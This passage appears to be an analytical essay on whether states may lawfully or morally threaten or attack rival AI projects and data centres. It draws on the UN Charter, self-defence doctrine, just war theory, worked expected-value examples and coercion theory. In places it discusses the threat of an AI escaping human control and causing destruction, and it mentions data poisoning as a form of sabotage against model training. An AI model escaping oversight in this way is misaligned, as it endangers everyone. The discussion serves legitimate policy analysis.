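Another difference is that when President Johnson let China test its bomb in 1964, he could still rely on American nuclear weapons to deter China from using it. A government that feared a Chinese AI only as a tool of Chinese power could rely on the same deterrent, but it would be no help against an AI that nobody controlled. The peaceful outcome of 1964 therefore doesn't show whether the fear of losing control of an AI is justified.

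Nobody has eliminated an established nuclear power's arsenal by force. Israel, the United States and others attacked countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The main exception is Iraq, which fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. An American attack on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese attack on American ones, would leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact. The closest precedents are therefore the American debate about attacking the Soviet Union after 1949 and the Soviet threats against China's nuclear sites in 1969. In both cases the target already had the bomb, and the stronger side did not attack.

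## Would threatening or attacking an AI project be lawful?

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor as a violation of international law. A state that bombed a data centre because of what its owner might build there would probably have an even weaker legal case, since a data centre has many more harmless uses than a reactor.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the treaty that founded the United Nations in 1945, forbids both "the threat or use of force" against another state. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions:

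- the state where the force takes place consents to it
- the Security Council authorises it
- the state using force is defending itself

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Self-defence must be necessary, meaning that peaceful measures would not work, and proportionate, meaning that it does no more than is needed to stop the attack. The defending state must also immediately report its actions to the Security Council. A government that sabotages a rival in secret can hardly do that, so it would have trouble claiming self-defence later.

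### How close must an attack be?

Read literally, Article 51 allows force only after an attack has begun. Many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack, which they call anticipatory self-defence. They usually rely on the case of the Caroline, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, argued that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

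Webster's formula can justify a preemptive attack but not a preventive one. According to the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, quoted in Middle East Eye, most international lawyers consider preventive force "legally untenable".

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, thinks the traditional rule is too strict for modern weapons. He sets out an alternative, the "last window of opportunity" test, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under this test, a state may strike first if its enemy has committed itself to attacking, has the means to do so, and will soon be impossible to stop, even if the attack itself is still some time away.

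This approach has some appeal for fast technologies. An AI that can disable an enemy's defences might do so within minutes of the order, leaving the victim no time to respond. Waiting could also make the system harder to destroy, because its owner could copy it to many sites. Schmitt makes a similar point about an Iranian nuclear bomb, which Iran could hide underground once it was finished.

Grimal and Pollard (2023), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, suggest that AI could itself justify earlier attacks. Normally a state can't show in 2021 that force is its last resort against a danger it expects in 2029, because it has eight years to try something else. Grimal and Pollard imagine an AI that calculates every move in advance, like a chess engine, and finds that acting early would do less harm. They admit that this is "undeniably controversial". No government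 knows a rival's plans as completely as a chess engine knows the rules and the board. Other countries would also have to trust a forecast from the attacker's own software.

Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) raises the more basic objection that at most four governments have endorsed Schmitt's test: the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel. The 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, mostly developing countries, have rejected any widening of Article 51. Customary law, the unwritten part of international law, depends on what states generally do and accept as law, so four governments can't change it by themselves.

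The article also warns that the test makes honest mistakes more likely and gives aggressors an easy excuse. Its best evidence is the shift in Schmitt's own position. In 2022, when he rejected Russia's justification for invading Ukraine, he required that the enemy already be able to attack. In 2025, he thought it reasonable to count a capability that Iran might acquire soon. Applying the test to AI would stretch it further, because nobody knows whether a given project will produce a decisive weapon.

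The article concedes that waiting for an attack to begin may be too strict in an age of hypersonic missiles. This is a good reason to let a state act when an enemy is about to launch a missile, but not when it merely fears a rival's research. Both sides could also use a looser rule. China could claim that its last window of opportunity was closing whenever an American laboratory started a large training run.

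### Threats and the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether threatening or using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The court's advisory opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996) is not binding but carries a lot of weight. The court held that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. It would therefore be unlawful to threaten force to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A demand that China close an AI laboratory or face airstrikes closely fits that description.

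If the threatened strike was unlawful, the allies would therefore break the law by announcing it early, as Yudkowsky wanted, even if they never had to carry it out.

A state may lawfully threaten to defend itself if the defence would be lawful. China could therefore warn that it would use force to stop an attack on its data centres. A threat to bomb American data centres in revenge would be harder to justify, because states generally regard armed reprisals in peacetime as unlawful.

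The judges of the International Court of Justice split seven to seven on whether using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, and the court's president used his casting vote to decide that it would. According to the court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, the court could not decide whether this held in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might appeal to this passage, but it would still have to show that it was acting in self-defence, which a fear about the future does not establish.

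### A rival trains a more capable model

Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not use force in self-defence. Schmitt's test would not permit force either, because a company training a model has not decided to attack anyone.

Countries are generally free to develop new military technology unless they have agreed not to. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) wants international law to deal with dangerous technologies before a war begins. Such rules might make some AI projects illegal, but breaking them would not by itself give other states a right to bomb the offender.

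Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because governments have had decades to claim a right to stop their spread by force. In *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Lieber Institute, 2025), military law professor Terry Gill finds that no such right has emerged. He points out that the muted response to Israel's raid on Syria does not count as support for a new rule.

The United States has also avoided relying on a right to prevent future threats. *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, sets out the American case for the 2026 attacks on Iran, arguing that the United States was defending itself and Israel and that an armed conflict with Iran had begun before the bombing. There is no comparable conflict with China that an American government could use to justify striking a Chinese laboratory.

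### A rival is about to disarm one's nuclear forces

The case for self-defence is much stronger if the rival has decided to attack. Suppose China had convincing evidence that within hours the United States would use an AI to disable China's nuclear command system and then bomb its missiles. The attack would be imminent even by the traditional standard, so China could lawfully use force to stop it if nothing else would work.

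If the United States had only acquired the ability to disarm China, China would not have a legal right to strike first. Powerful countries have long been able to defeat weaker ones, and that has never made it lawful for the weaker ones to attack first. Schmitt's test might allow China to act somewhat earlier than the traditional rule does, but China would still need evidence that the United States had decided to attack.

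China would also have to choose its target carefully. If the American military had already copied the AI to its own networks, destroying the data centre that trained it would not stop the attack, so the strike would not meet the legal requirement of necessity.

### A project loses control of its system

The law is least suited to the danger that worries Yudkowsky most, an AI that nobody controls. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defense against an armed attack, but such an AI may threaten everyone without any state having attacked anyone.

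The closest precedent is the use of force against terrorists. The United States and some other countries claim a right to attack armed groups on another state's territory if that state's government is unwilling or unable to stop them. A state could make a similar argument if an escaped AI were already causing deaths and destruction from data centres abroad and the host government could not shut them down. The doctrine is disputed even for terrorists, and it would not cover a project that might lose control of its AI next year.

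A government might instead plead necessity, a defence in international law for a state that breaks an obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent danger. But necessity cannot excuse violating a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. Gill notes that the prohibition on force is widely accepted as such a norm.

An attack could be lawful if the government of the country where the project is based consented to it. If that government was as frightened as everyone else, it might shut down the system itself or invite another country to help destroy the machines.

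If it refused, an attack could be illegal but still be tolerated to some degree. Gill gives the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing during the Kosovo crisis of 1999 as possible examples. He says that in both cases a negotiated settlement was practically unattainable and the force used did not exceed what the emergency required. A narrow strike on an AI that was already out of control would be more likely to be tolerated than an attack on a laboratory that was merely ahead of its rivals.

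### The Security Council and the veto

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorise military action against a threat to peace without waiting for an armed attack. Council authorisation is therefore the most promising legal route for stopping a dangerous AI project. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) describes a Council mandate as the only way to use force lawfully in the global interest.

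A Security Council resolution authorising force needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Because these five permanent members can veto action against themselves, the Council could authorise a strike on a data centre in a smaller country if they agreed, but not on the American and Chinese projects that cause most of the concern. A veto does not give the states that wanted the strike a right to act alone.

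Chatham House also warns that governments seem to be deferring less to international law. A frightened leader might well ignore the law, but allies could still ask about the legal basis for an attack before letting bombers use their bases.

### Could a treaty permit the attack?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let member states use force against superintelligence projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that the draft makes this explicit because clear incentives should make the ban more effective. Under *Article XII*, as published by If Anyone Builds It, members could sabotage a project or destroy its hardware, whether or not the state responsible had joined the treaty.

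The best legal argument for using force against a treaty member is that it consented when it signed. The African Union's founding treaty sets a partial precedent by letting the union intervene in a member state in response to genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But a government that was secretly building superintelligence would probably withdraw its consent before an attack, and lawyers disagree about whether its earlier consent would still count. States' obligations under the UN Charter also override those under other treaties, and a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void.

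A treaty can't take away the rights of a country that never joined. The draft therefore relies on self-defence, which it says "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. Members would also promise not to treat a proper enforcement action as aggression, but their promise would not bind a non-member under attack. If nearly every state signed, the treaty might help change customary law. Until then, an attack on a non-member would need the same justification as any other attack.

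### Sabotage that falls short of force

A state has more legal freedom to use cyberattacks than physical attacks. Corn and Jensen think that data poisoning, in which a saboteur corrupts the data a model learns from, would probably not count as a use of force. Many lawyers believe that the Stuxnet cyberattack was a use of force because it caused physical damage, but no state has officially said so.

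Sabotage below the level of force can still break the rule against intervening in another country's affairs, but only if it involves coercion over something that country is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say the saboteur's purpose therefore matters. Corrupting a data set to make China change its policy is more likely to be unlawful than corrupting it only to slow a project down.

This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because using mild sabotage as a warning, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, makes it look more coercive. A government that wanted to stay within the law would do better to keep quiet about the sabotage, but the sabotage would then be a much weaker deterrent.

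Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed operations could slow China's AI development without breaking international law. Some governments would disagree. France, for example, holds that breaking into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty even without force or coercion, though Britain denies that any such separate rule exists. If an operation were unlawful, the victim could respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts, short of force, meant to make the offender stop.

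### When a data centre is a military target

Once one state attacks another, the law of war governs how both fight, regardless of who was in the wrong. A data centre can therefore be a lawful target even for a state that started the war unlawfully, and a state acting in self-defence can still commit a war crime by attacking one.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these rules to the March 2026 strikes in the Gulf. A data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would offer a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software would qualify, as would one that the army was definitely going to use, but a possible future use is not enough.

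Most data centres that train commercial AI would therefore be civilian, even if a rival feared what the models might become. Having trained a military AI in the past would not make a data centre a lawful target either. When in doubt, an attacker must treat the building as civilian. Iranian media said the Gulf strikes were meant to find out how the centres supported the enemy's military, but an attacker must establish that before striking.

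Commercial and military work often share a building. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that cloud companies may run both on the same machines, separated by software. On the prevailing view, military use of part of a building can make the whole building a military objective.

Even then, the attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker expects. Lawyers disagree about which damage counts as civilian harm. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a building that an attacker cannot hit separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, so under its approach, destroying servers used only by civilians in such a building would weigh against an attack.

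Both approaches count deaths and injuries outside the building that the attacker could foresee, such as those caused by a hospital losing a vital computer system. Being unable to check a bank balance does not count. Whether losing a service can count without physical harm is unsettled.

Backups make an attack harder to justify. If the rival can restore its model elsewhere, destroying one data centre brings only a small military advantage, which can't outweigh much civilian harm. Preventing a rival's total victory through superintelligence is legally too speculative a benefit to count as concrete and direct, though someone who expected such a victory might argue that preventing it is worth almost any number of deaths.

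The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. Under the Red Cross's approach, this could mean disabling the military servers with a cyberattack or hitting only one part of the building. The engineers inside are normally civilians, who are protected from attack unless they directly take part in the fighting. Someone running a cyberattack for the army might lose that protection, but training a general-purpose model would be too far removed from any particular attack to count as direct participation.

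Experts still disagree about whether the strikes on data centres in the Gulf were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes, while Just Security says there is too little public information to judge definitively. Much depends on whether any military was using the data centres, which neither Amazon's customers nor most governments could easily check.

The owner's government must also do what it feasibly can to protect civilians from attack, for example by keeping military AI off the servers that hospitals and banks depend on. If it fails to, the attacker must still take the civilians into account.

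## Could preventive force against an AI project be morally justified?

Breaking the law is sometimes right, so the legal objections don't settle whether a state may morally attack an AI project. Just war theorists, who study when war is right and how to fight it, generally allow force against an attack that has begun or is about to begin. They disagree about preventive war, and most allow it rarely or never. But they usually have in mind an enemy who might invade in a few years, and some of their arguments lead to different conclusions if the danger is that everyone will die.

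### Threats and shifts in power

The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, rejects wars that aim only to stop a rival from growing stronger, because they kill soldiers who "may or may not represent a distant danger" and who were doing nothing wrong. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Debating Preemptive War*, he raised the same objection in 2002 to the planned invasion of Iraq, which he called preventive because nobody expected an Iraqi attack "tomorrow or next Tuesday".

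But he doesn't require a state to wait until an attack is imminent. It may use force against a "sufficient threat", which has three parts:

- an obvious intention to do harm
- enough active preparation to make that intention dangerous
- a situation in which doing anything except fighting greatly increases the risk

Walzer's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He thinks Egypt probably didn't mean to start a war. But it had massed troops near the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser had said that if war came, the goal would be Israel's destruction. Egypt could keep its regular army in place indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who couldn't stay in uniform for long, so Israel had little time for diplomacy.

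Building a powerful AI doesn't by itself meet this test. Boasting doesn't count as a threat, so a speech promising AI dominance wouldn't be enough. The military build-up of an ordinary arms race doesn't count either, unless it breaks a limit that the states have agreed on, formally or tacitly. To justify an attack, the rival would have to do something closer to what Egypt did, such as announcing that it would use its AI to overthrow another government and then preparing its armed forces to do so.

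A treaty limiting training runs would make a secret project look much more threatening. But Fabre, in *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*, argues that defending a rule for its own sake can't justify killing. The attacker has to point to the harm the rule was meant to prevent. If a government broke the limit to train a harmless medical model, the violation would not be a reason to kill anyone.

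Walzer also warns against treating hostile acts short of war, even violent ones, as signs that war is coming, because they may be "an offer to quarrel within limits". Mild sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would fit this description, so a victim would struggle to justify a missile strike in response to a corrupted training run.

His test doesn't fit the fear of losing control of AI, because a reckless laboratory may be about to kill everyone without intending to hurt anybody.

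### If every state had the same right

Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, expects that there would be far too many wars if states generally followed a rule that allowed preventive attacks. Governments would have to estimate distant risks. Reasonable people disagree about such risks, and fear makes people judge them badly. A rival's leaders may not even know what they will want in a few years. The rule would also make rivals more dangerous to each other, because each would know that the other might attack based on a calculation nobody else could predict.

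Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, explains why this danger is self-reinforcing. Waiting is fairly safe when states hardly ever attack first, but once they claim a right to do so, each has more reason to fear the other and to act before it does. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who will try to kill their victims whatever the victims do, since a threat can't make them any more hostile. The same might be true of a hostile superintelligence, but an attack on its data centre would also be an attack on a government, and governments do respond to threats.

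Luban allows preventive war against rogue states, which he defines as militaristic states with an ideology that favours violence, a record of using it and a growing ability to threaten others. His model is Hitler's Germany in the mid-1930s. Neither the United States nor China closely resembles it, but each could list many of the other's wars and threats, and would be tempted to do so if it wanted to use Luban's exception.

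For rogue states, Luban measures imminence by how likely an attack is rather than how soon it will come, and he suggests a threshold of 80 per cent as an illustration. He refuses to reach that threshold by adding up small risks over time. If the chance of attack is 10 per cent a year, the cumulative chance passes 80 per cent after just over 15 years, but a rival that is so unlikely to attack in any given year probably doesn't intend to. *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* similarly proposes that the certainty of the wrong matters, not how close it is. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) also makes the justification depend on how well the side striking first knows the threat. Bombing an AI project would be hard to justify by these standards, because well-informed people's estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone range from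 almost zero to almost certain.

Luban also excludes threats to prosperity. Otherwise, he says, Japan would have been right to attack Pearl Harbor, since the American navy could cut off imports that the Japanese economy needed. By the same reasoning, export controls that held back China's AI industry wouldn't justify China in bombing American laboratories, and the United States couldn't attack China just because AGI might make China richer.

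### Are the engineers liable?

Killing people also requires a justification that applies to them in particular. The philosopher David Rodin holds that people who have not yet done wrong are not liable to attack, meaning they keep their right not to be attacked. On this view, a state may not kill the staff of an AI project for what their government might do later.

*War as Self-Defense* (McMahan 2004) cites Rodin's point that soldiers fighting a defensive war may kill enemies who are asleep or retreating, even though those enemies pose no immediate threat. But nobody is at war when a preventive attack begins, so the attacker can't rely on that permission.

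McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, agrees that liability depends on what people have done, but he thinks preparing to do wrong can be enough. He imagines someone who is seriously considering a murder, which raises the intended victim's risk from almost nothing to 10 per cent. If the only chance to stop this person is now, McMahan sees no reason why the innocent victim should bear the risk. Leaders who plan an unjust war are liable for the same reason.

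A preventive war usually kills soldiers, who may know nothing about the plans it is meant to stop. McMahan argues that soldiers can still be liable to attack if they chose to join up and would obey an order to fight in an unjust war. Few soldiers refuse such orders, and everyone who enlists knows that. Soldiers who joined under pressure are less responsible, and those the state gave no choice are not liable.

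AI engineers usually choose their jobs freely and could find others, so they have less of an excuse than many soldiers. But if the fear is that one country will use AI to dominate another, somebody else has to decide to use it that way, and the engineers may have no part in the attack. They are more like people who design weapons in peacetime than like soldiers. Unless they know that their government is planning aggression, the case for killing them is weak.

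The case for force is stronger if the fear is loss of control, because the engineers' own work could cause the disaster without anyone ordering an attack. McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian is morally permitted to kill the driver if there is no other way to survive, because the driver chose to drive despite the small but known risk of killing someone. Engineers who carry on with a project that they believe has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone are far more responsible than that driver.

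Good intentions might not protect them either. On McMahan's account, soldiers who enlist for admirable reasons can still be liable if their government is in fact preparing an unjust war. An engineer who joins a reckless laboratory to make it safer could likewise be liable if her work brings the disaster closer.

However, a 10 per cent risk may only mean that nobody knows whether people can control the system. If they can, the engineers aren't threatening anyone. McMahan considers an actor who pretends to be a murderer so convincingly that a frightened man shoots him, and finds it hard to believe that the actor had lost his right to life. The engineers may likewise only appear dangerous. An attacker who accepted the 10 per cent estimate would have to admit there was a 90 per cent chance that the engineers would not have caused the disaster.

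*The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, a review essay on McMahan's work, raises a further problem about how much responsibility makes someone liable to be killed. If a little is enough, then the chip designers, the electricians and perhaps the paying customers are liable too. If it takes a lot, most of the engineers are not liable. It is hard to find a standard that would justify killing a junior programmer but not the person who installed the cooling system.

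Killing the engineers also has to be necessary. If an attacker could destroy the machines while the building was empty, even a reckless engineer's liability would not justify killing her. Warning the staff to leave might give the company time to copy the model, but the company could often have done so already.

### Recklessness without hostile intent

Luban argues that a threat can justify preventive war only if the other state's intentions are what make it grave. Without this condition, he says, a country could justify attacking another for emitting greenhouse gases. He accepts that people killed by toxic waste from across the border are just as dead as people killed by terrorists, but he excludes reckless states on the practical ground that including them would permit too many wars.

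That reason is less persuasive if the rule covers only recklessness that could kill everyone. Many countries pollute, but very few do anything that might cause human extinction. A driver who doesn't mean to hurt anyone can still be liable to defensive force, so it would be odd if a government that knowingly risked every life on Earth could never be.

The practical objection applies again when both sides are reckless. In a race to superintelligence, the United States and China might each be right that the other's project is too dangerous. A rule that allowed force against reckless projects would then let each attack the other. Luban gives the right to use force only to the state under threat, but an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens every country, so this would hardly limit the number of possible attackers. India, for example, would have as good a claim as the United States and could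 use it to justify attacking American laboratories.

One remedy is to require the attacker to stop any comparable work of its own before using force. This would make it harder to disguise an attempt to win the race as an attempt to save humanity, though a sincere government could still attack by mistake.

### The lesser evil

Some of the people an attack kills will not be liable on any theory. The Intercept (2026) notes that the Amazon data centres Iran hit in March served customers throughout the Middle East. If an attack led to nuclear war, most of the dead would have had nothing to do with AI.

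McMahan allows a state to kill people who have not forfeited their right to life only when doing so is the lesser evil. The attacker still wrongs them, and they or their families are owed compensation. The attack has to save more people than it kills if their deaths are a side effect, and far more if the attacker kills them deliberately as a means to its goal.

A preventive war is almost certain to kill people, while the attack it is meant to prevent might never have come. McMahan therefore thinks that only a near-apocalyptic danger could justify preventive war as the lesser evil, which rules out most such wars. Human extinction is the kind of danger he has in mind, so his argument could still allow force in the case that worries Yudkowsky. It gives much less support to a government that fears domination, unless that government has good reason to expect something close to mass killing.

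Yudkowsky argued that the owner of the data centre would be responsible for any nuclear war that followed an attack on it. The owner would deserve much of the blame. But an attacker who can foresee two billion deaths, no matter who fires the missiles, still has to weigh those deaths when deciding whether to attack.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an AI project has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, an expected loss of 800 million lives. A strike would remove a fifth of that risk, saving 160 million expected lives. But the strike has a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, an expected loss of 40 million lives. On these figures, the strike would save four times as many expected lives as it would take.

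If the project's risk is only 1 per cent, the verdict reverses:

| Chance that the project kills everyone | Expected lives saved by a strike | Expected lives lost in nuclear war | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 million | 40 million | 120 million saved |
| 2.5% | 40 million | 40 million | None |
| 1% | 16 million | 40 million | 24 million lost |

These numbers are invented, and small changes in the estimates can matter a lot. At a project risk of 10 per cent, the strike stops being worthwhile if the chance of nuclear war is above 8 per cent, or if the strike removes less than a twentieth of the project's risk. The second possibility is a serious worry, because a strike that only delays the project may not make it any safer, and an angry government might order the engineers to work faster.

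People who agree on the ethics can reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the risk is 10 per cent and the other thinks it is 1 per cent. Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. If nine advisers put the risk at 0.1 per cent and a tenth puts it at 30 per cent, the average is about 3.1 per cent. That is high enough to favour a strike, even though nine of the ten think a strike would be a terrible mistake. Using the median would avoid this, but it would ignore the one adviser who might have noticed something important.

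The problem gets worse if several governments can each decide to attack. Suppose the true risk is 1 per cent, too low to justify a strike, and each of five governments has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly estimating it at above 2.5 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will attack. This is a strong argument for Luban's approach of judging the rule as well as the individual decision.

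A government that has attacked once may also be tempted to continue. In *Unsatisfying Wars*, Blum and Luban (2014) examine how each further step in a war can reduce future risk while doing more violence now. Suppose that in the example every strike removes a fifth of the remaining risk and has the same 2 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war. Each of the first seven strikes would save more lives in expectation than it took, but together they would carry a 13 per cent chance of nuclear war. After that, another strike would take more lives in expectation than it saved. The government would have to stop while the project still had about a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a leader who wanted to remove the danger completely would go on too long.

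### When tiny chances seem to justify anything

The example counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent any future generations. If those generations would have included 100 trillion people, a strike that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million expected lives, outweighing the 40 million expected deaths from nuclear war. Nobody could rule out so small an effect from a particular strike, so a government could use this reasoning to defend almost any attack, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

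The same reasoning could equally rule out the strike. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war would add 20 in a million to the risk of extinction, twenty times as much as the strike removed. The decision would then depend on two numbers that nobody has a good way to estimate.

If a government ignored every risk below some cut-off, it could miss a large danger made up of many small ones. A hundred laboratories that each had a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone would together be nearly as dangerous as the project in the example. A better rule is to ask for evidence before acting on an estimate, especially when the estimated probability is tiny and matters only because the stakes are so large.

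None of this is an objection to acting on a 10 per cent risk. People take precautions against much smaller dangers, and Compton's limit on the risk from the first atomic test was three in a million. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rely on tiny chances. He thinks extinction is the obvious result of building superintelligence with present methods, so critics should argue that his estimate is wrong.

### Refusing to act is also a gamble

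A government that decides not to attack leaves everyone exposed to the project's risk without their consent. In the example, an average person has a 10 per cent chance of being killed by the AI. A strike reduces this to 8 per cent and adds a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war, so it makes the average person safer. Someone who accepts these numbers can't defend inaction by saying that it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives, because inaction puts those lives at greater risk.

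But the risks don't fall equally on everyone. A person who lives in a city that would certainly be destroyed in a nuclear war has a total risk of about 10 per cent with or without the strike, while someone on a remote island gets nearly the full benefit. If the project's risk is only 1 per cent, a strike increases the average person's chance of dying to 1.3 per cent.

Killing people is also morally different from failing to save them, which is why McMahan doesn't think it is enough for an attack to save only as many people as it kills. In the 10 per cent case, the strike is expected to save four times as many people as it kills, so this difference probably wouldn't rule it out, though it could matter if the numbers were closer.

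A large danger isn't always a reason for force. Fabre supports outside intervention in wars between states in principle, but concludes that outsiders should not intervene militarily when the threat to international peace is most serious. Leaders have to act under great uncertainty, and intervention may not deter as they hope. An attack on a nuclear power's AI project would have both problems.

The reply about gambling is weakest when it comes from a government with its own dangerous project. If it is wrong to let Chinese engineers take a 10 per cent chance with everyone's lives, it is also wrong to let American engineers do so, and Washington could reduce the risk from American projects without using military force.

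### Force as a last resort

Just war theory requires a state to try peaceful measures before going to war. Lango, in *Preventive Wars and Just War Principles*, applies this requirement even to an attack that has a just cause and Security Council approval. A state can't be required to try everything, because it could always hold more talks. Walzer says that measures short of war are better if they might work nearly as well, but nobody can say in advance how long to keep trying them.

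The example gives some idea of how long might be reasonable. Suppose that talks would take six months, that the project has a one in ten chance of being finished before they end, and that a successful agreement would remove the whole risk. If the talks fail, the government can still strike, but if the project finishes first, it is too late to do anything. Let q be the chance that the talks succeed when there is enough time. Talking first is better than striking at once if

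0.9 × [800q + 120(1 − q)] > 120

with the figures in millions of expected lives. This is true if q is above 2 per cent. Talks are worth trying even if they will almost certainly fail, because a strike removes only a fifth of the danger and an agreement could remove all of it. If the project had an even chance of being finished during the talks, q would have to be about 18 per cent.

Even a government that thinks it has run out of time can't honestly call force a last resort if it has demanded that its rival stop while its own laboratories continue. The most obvious peaceful solution is to offer to stop on equal terms, and although that offer might fail, the government hasn't tried it.

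### Who should decide?

Individual governments are badly placed to judge whether preventive force is justified, particularly when they are competing with the country they want to attack. An essay from the Carnegie Council suggests that preventive war would be clearly illegitimate in a world with an effective international authority to keep the peace, but no such authority exists. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) propose letting states use preventive force only under rules that hold them accountable.

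A state that wanted to attack would first make an agreement with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the Security Council. After the attack, an impartial body would check whether the state had told the truth and used proportionate force. It could penalise the attacker if the attack was unjustified, or the states that had opposed it if they were wrong. A powerful attacker might have to set money aside beforehand to ensure that it paid compensation. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have similar rules.

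*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects that Buchanan and Keohane have not shown how a state can be liable for an aggression it has not yet committed. Good procedures do not answer Rodin's objection, because a committee's vote cannot remove an innocent person's right to life. But good procedures can reduce the number of mistaken attacks, which would be valuable even if the objection is right.

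The proposal would be particularly hard to apply to AI. China would veto an attack on itself, and it would see a coalition of democracies as a group of American allies. Buchanan and Keohane cite a comparison of the veto to a fuse, which is meant to shut the Security Council down when the great powers are in sharp conflict. Bypassing the veto to attack a great power would remove that protection in the situation it is meant for. Presenting evidence in public would also warn the target, which could then copy its model to other sites.

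Checking the decision afterwards would be difficult too. Inspectors could look for weapons in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, but nobody could inspect an AI that was never finished. Laboratory records might show that the engineers had ignored warnings, but not that the system would have killed anyone. And if other states blocked an attack and the AI then killed everyone, nobody could penalise those states.

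Banta (2018), who calls such proposals "cosmopolitan preventive war", also raises the problem of what happens after the fighting. If an attack left the rival hostile and able to rebuild, the same argument for attacking could apply again within a year or two.

The most useful part of the scheme is the requirement to convince other governments beforehand. In the earlier example, five governments acting alone had a 41 per cent chance of at least one mistaken attack. If three of the five had to agree, the chance would fall below 1 per cent. This assumes that they judge the evidence independently. The improvement would be much smaller if all five relied on the same American intelligence.

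## Can it be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do?

An attack on a rival's AI project would probably kill people even if it achieved nothing, while a threat that works kills nobody. So someone who thinks bombing a data centre would be wrong could still favour threatening to do it.

### Threats, offers and warnings

Most recent work on coercion starts from a definition that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. Suppose the United States wants to keep China from starting a training run, and threatens a response that would make the run less attractive. On Nozick's definition, this is coercion if China believes the threat and holds back partly because of it. Neither a secret plan to bomb the site nor a threat that China ignores would count.

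Offers change people's choices too, but Nozick argues that a threat would leave someone worse off than some baseline, while an offer wouldn't. His best-known example is a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is an ordinary day, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to behave.

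Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is still the standard one, judges proposals against a moral baseline. A proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave them worse off than they are entitled to be, and if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction say that great powers already live under the threat of sabotage. If sabotage is treated as normal, a promise to leave a rival's data centre alone in return for restraint looks like an offer, but if the rival has a right to run the data centre in peace, the promise is a threat. On Wertheimer's account, whether it is coercive therefore depends on whether a state has a right to build superintelligence.

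A warning differs from a threat because the speaker doesn't commit to doing anything. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) borrows the example of a dancer who tells his partner that he will step on her foot unless she keeps time. This is a warning if he means by accident and a threat if he means on purpose. Telling Beijing that its AI might escape is likewise a warning, but telling it that it will be hit with missiles is a threat, however much the speaker would regret firing them.

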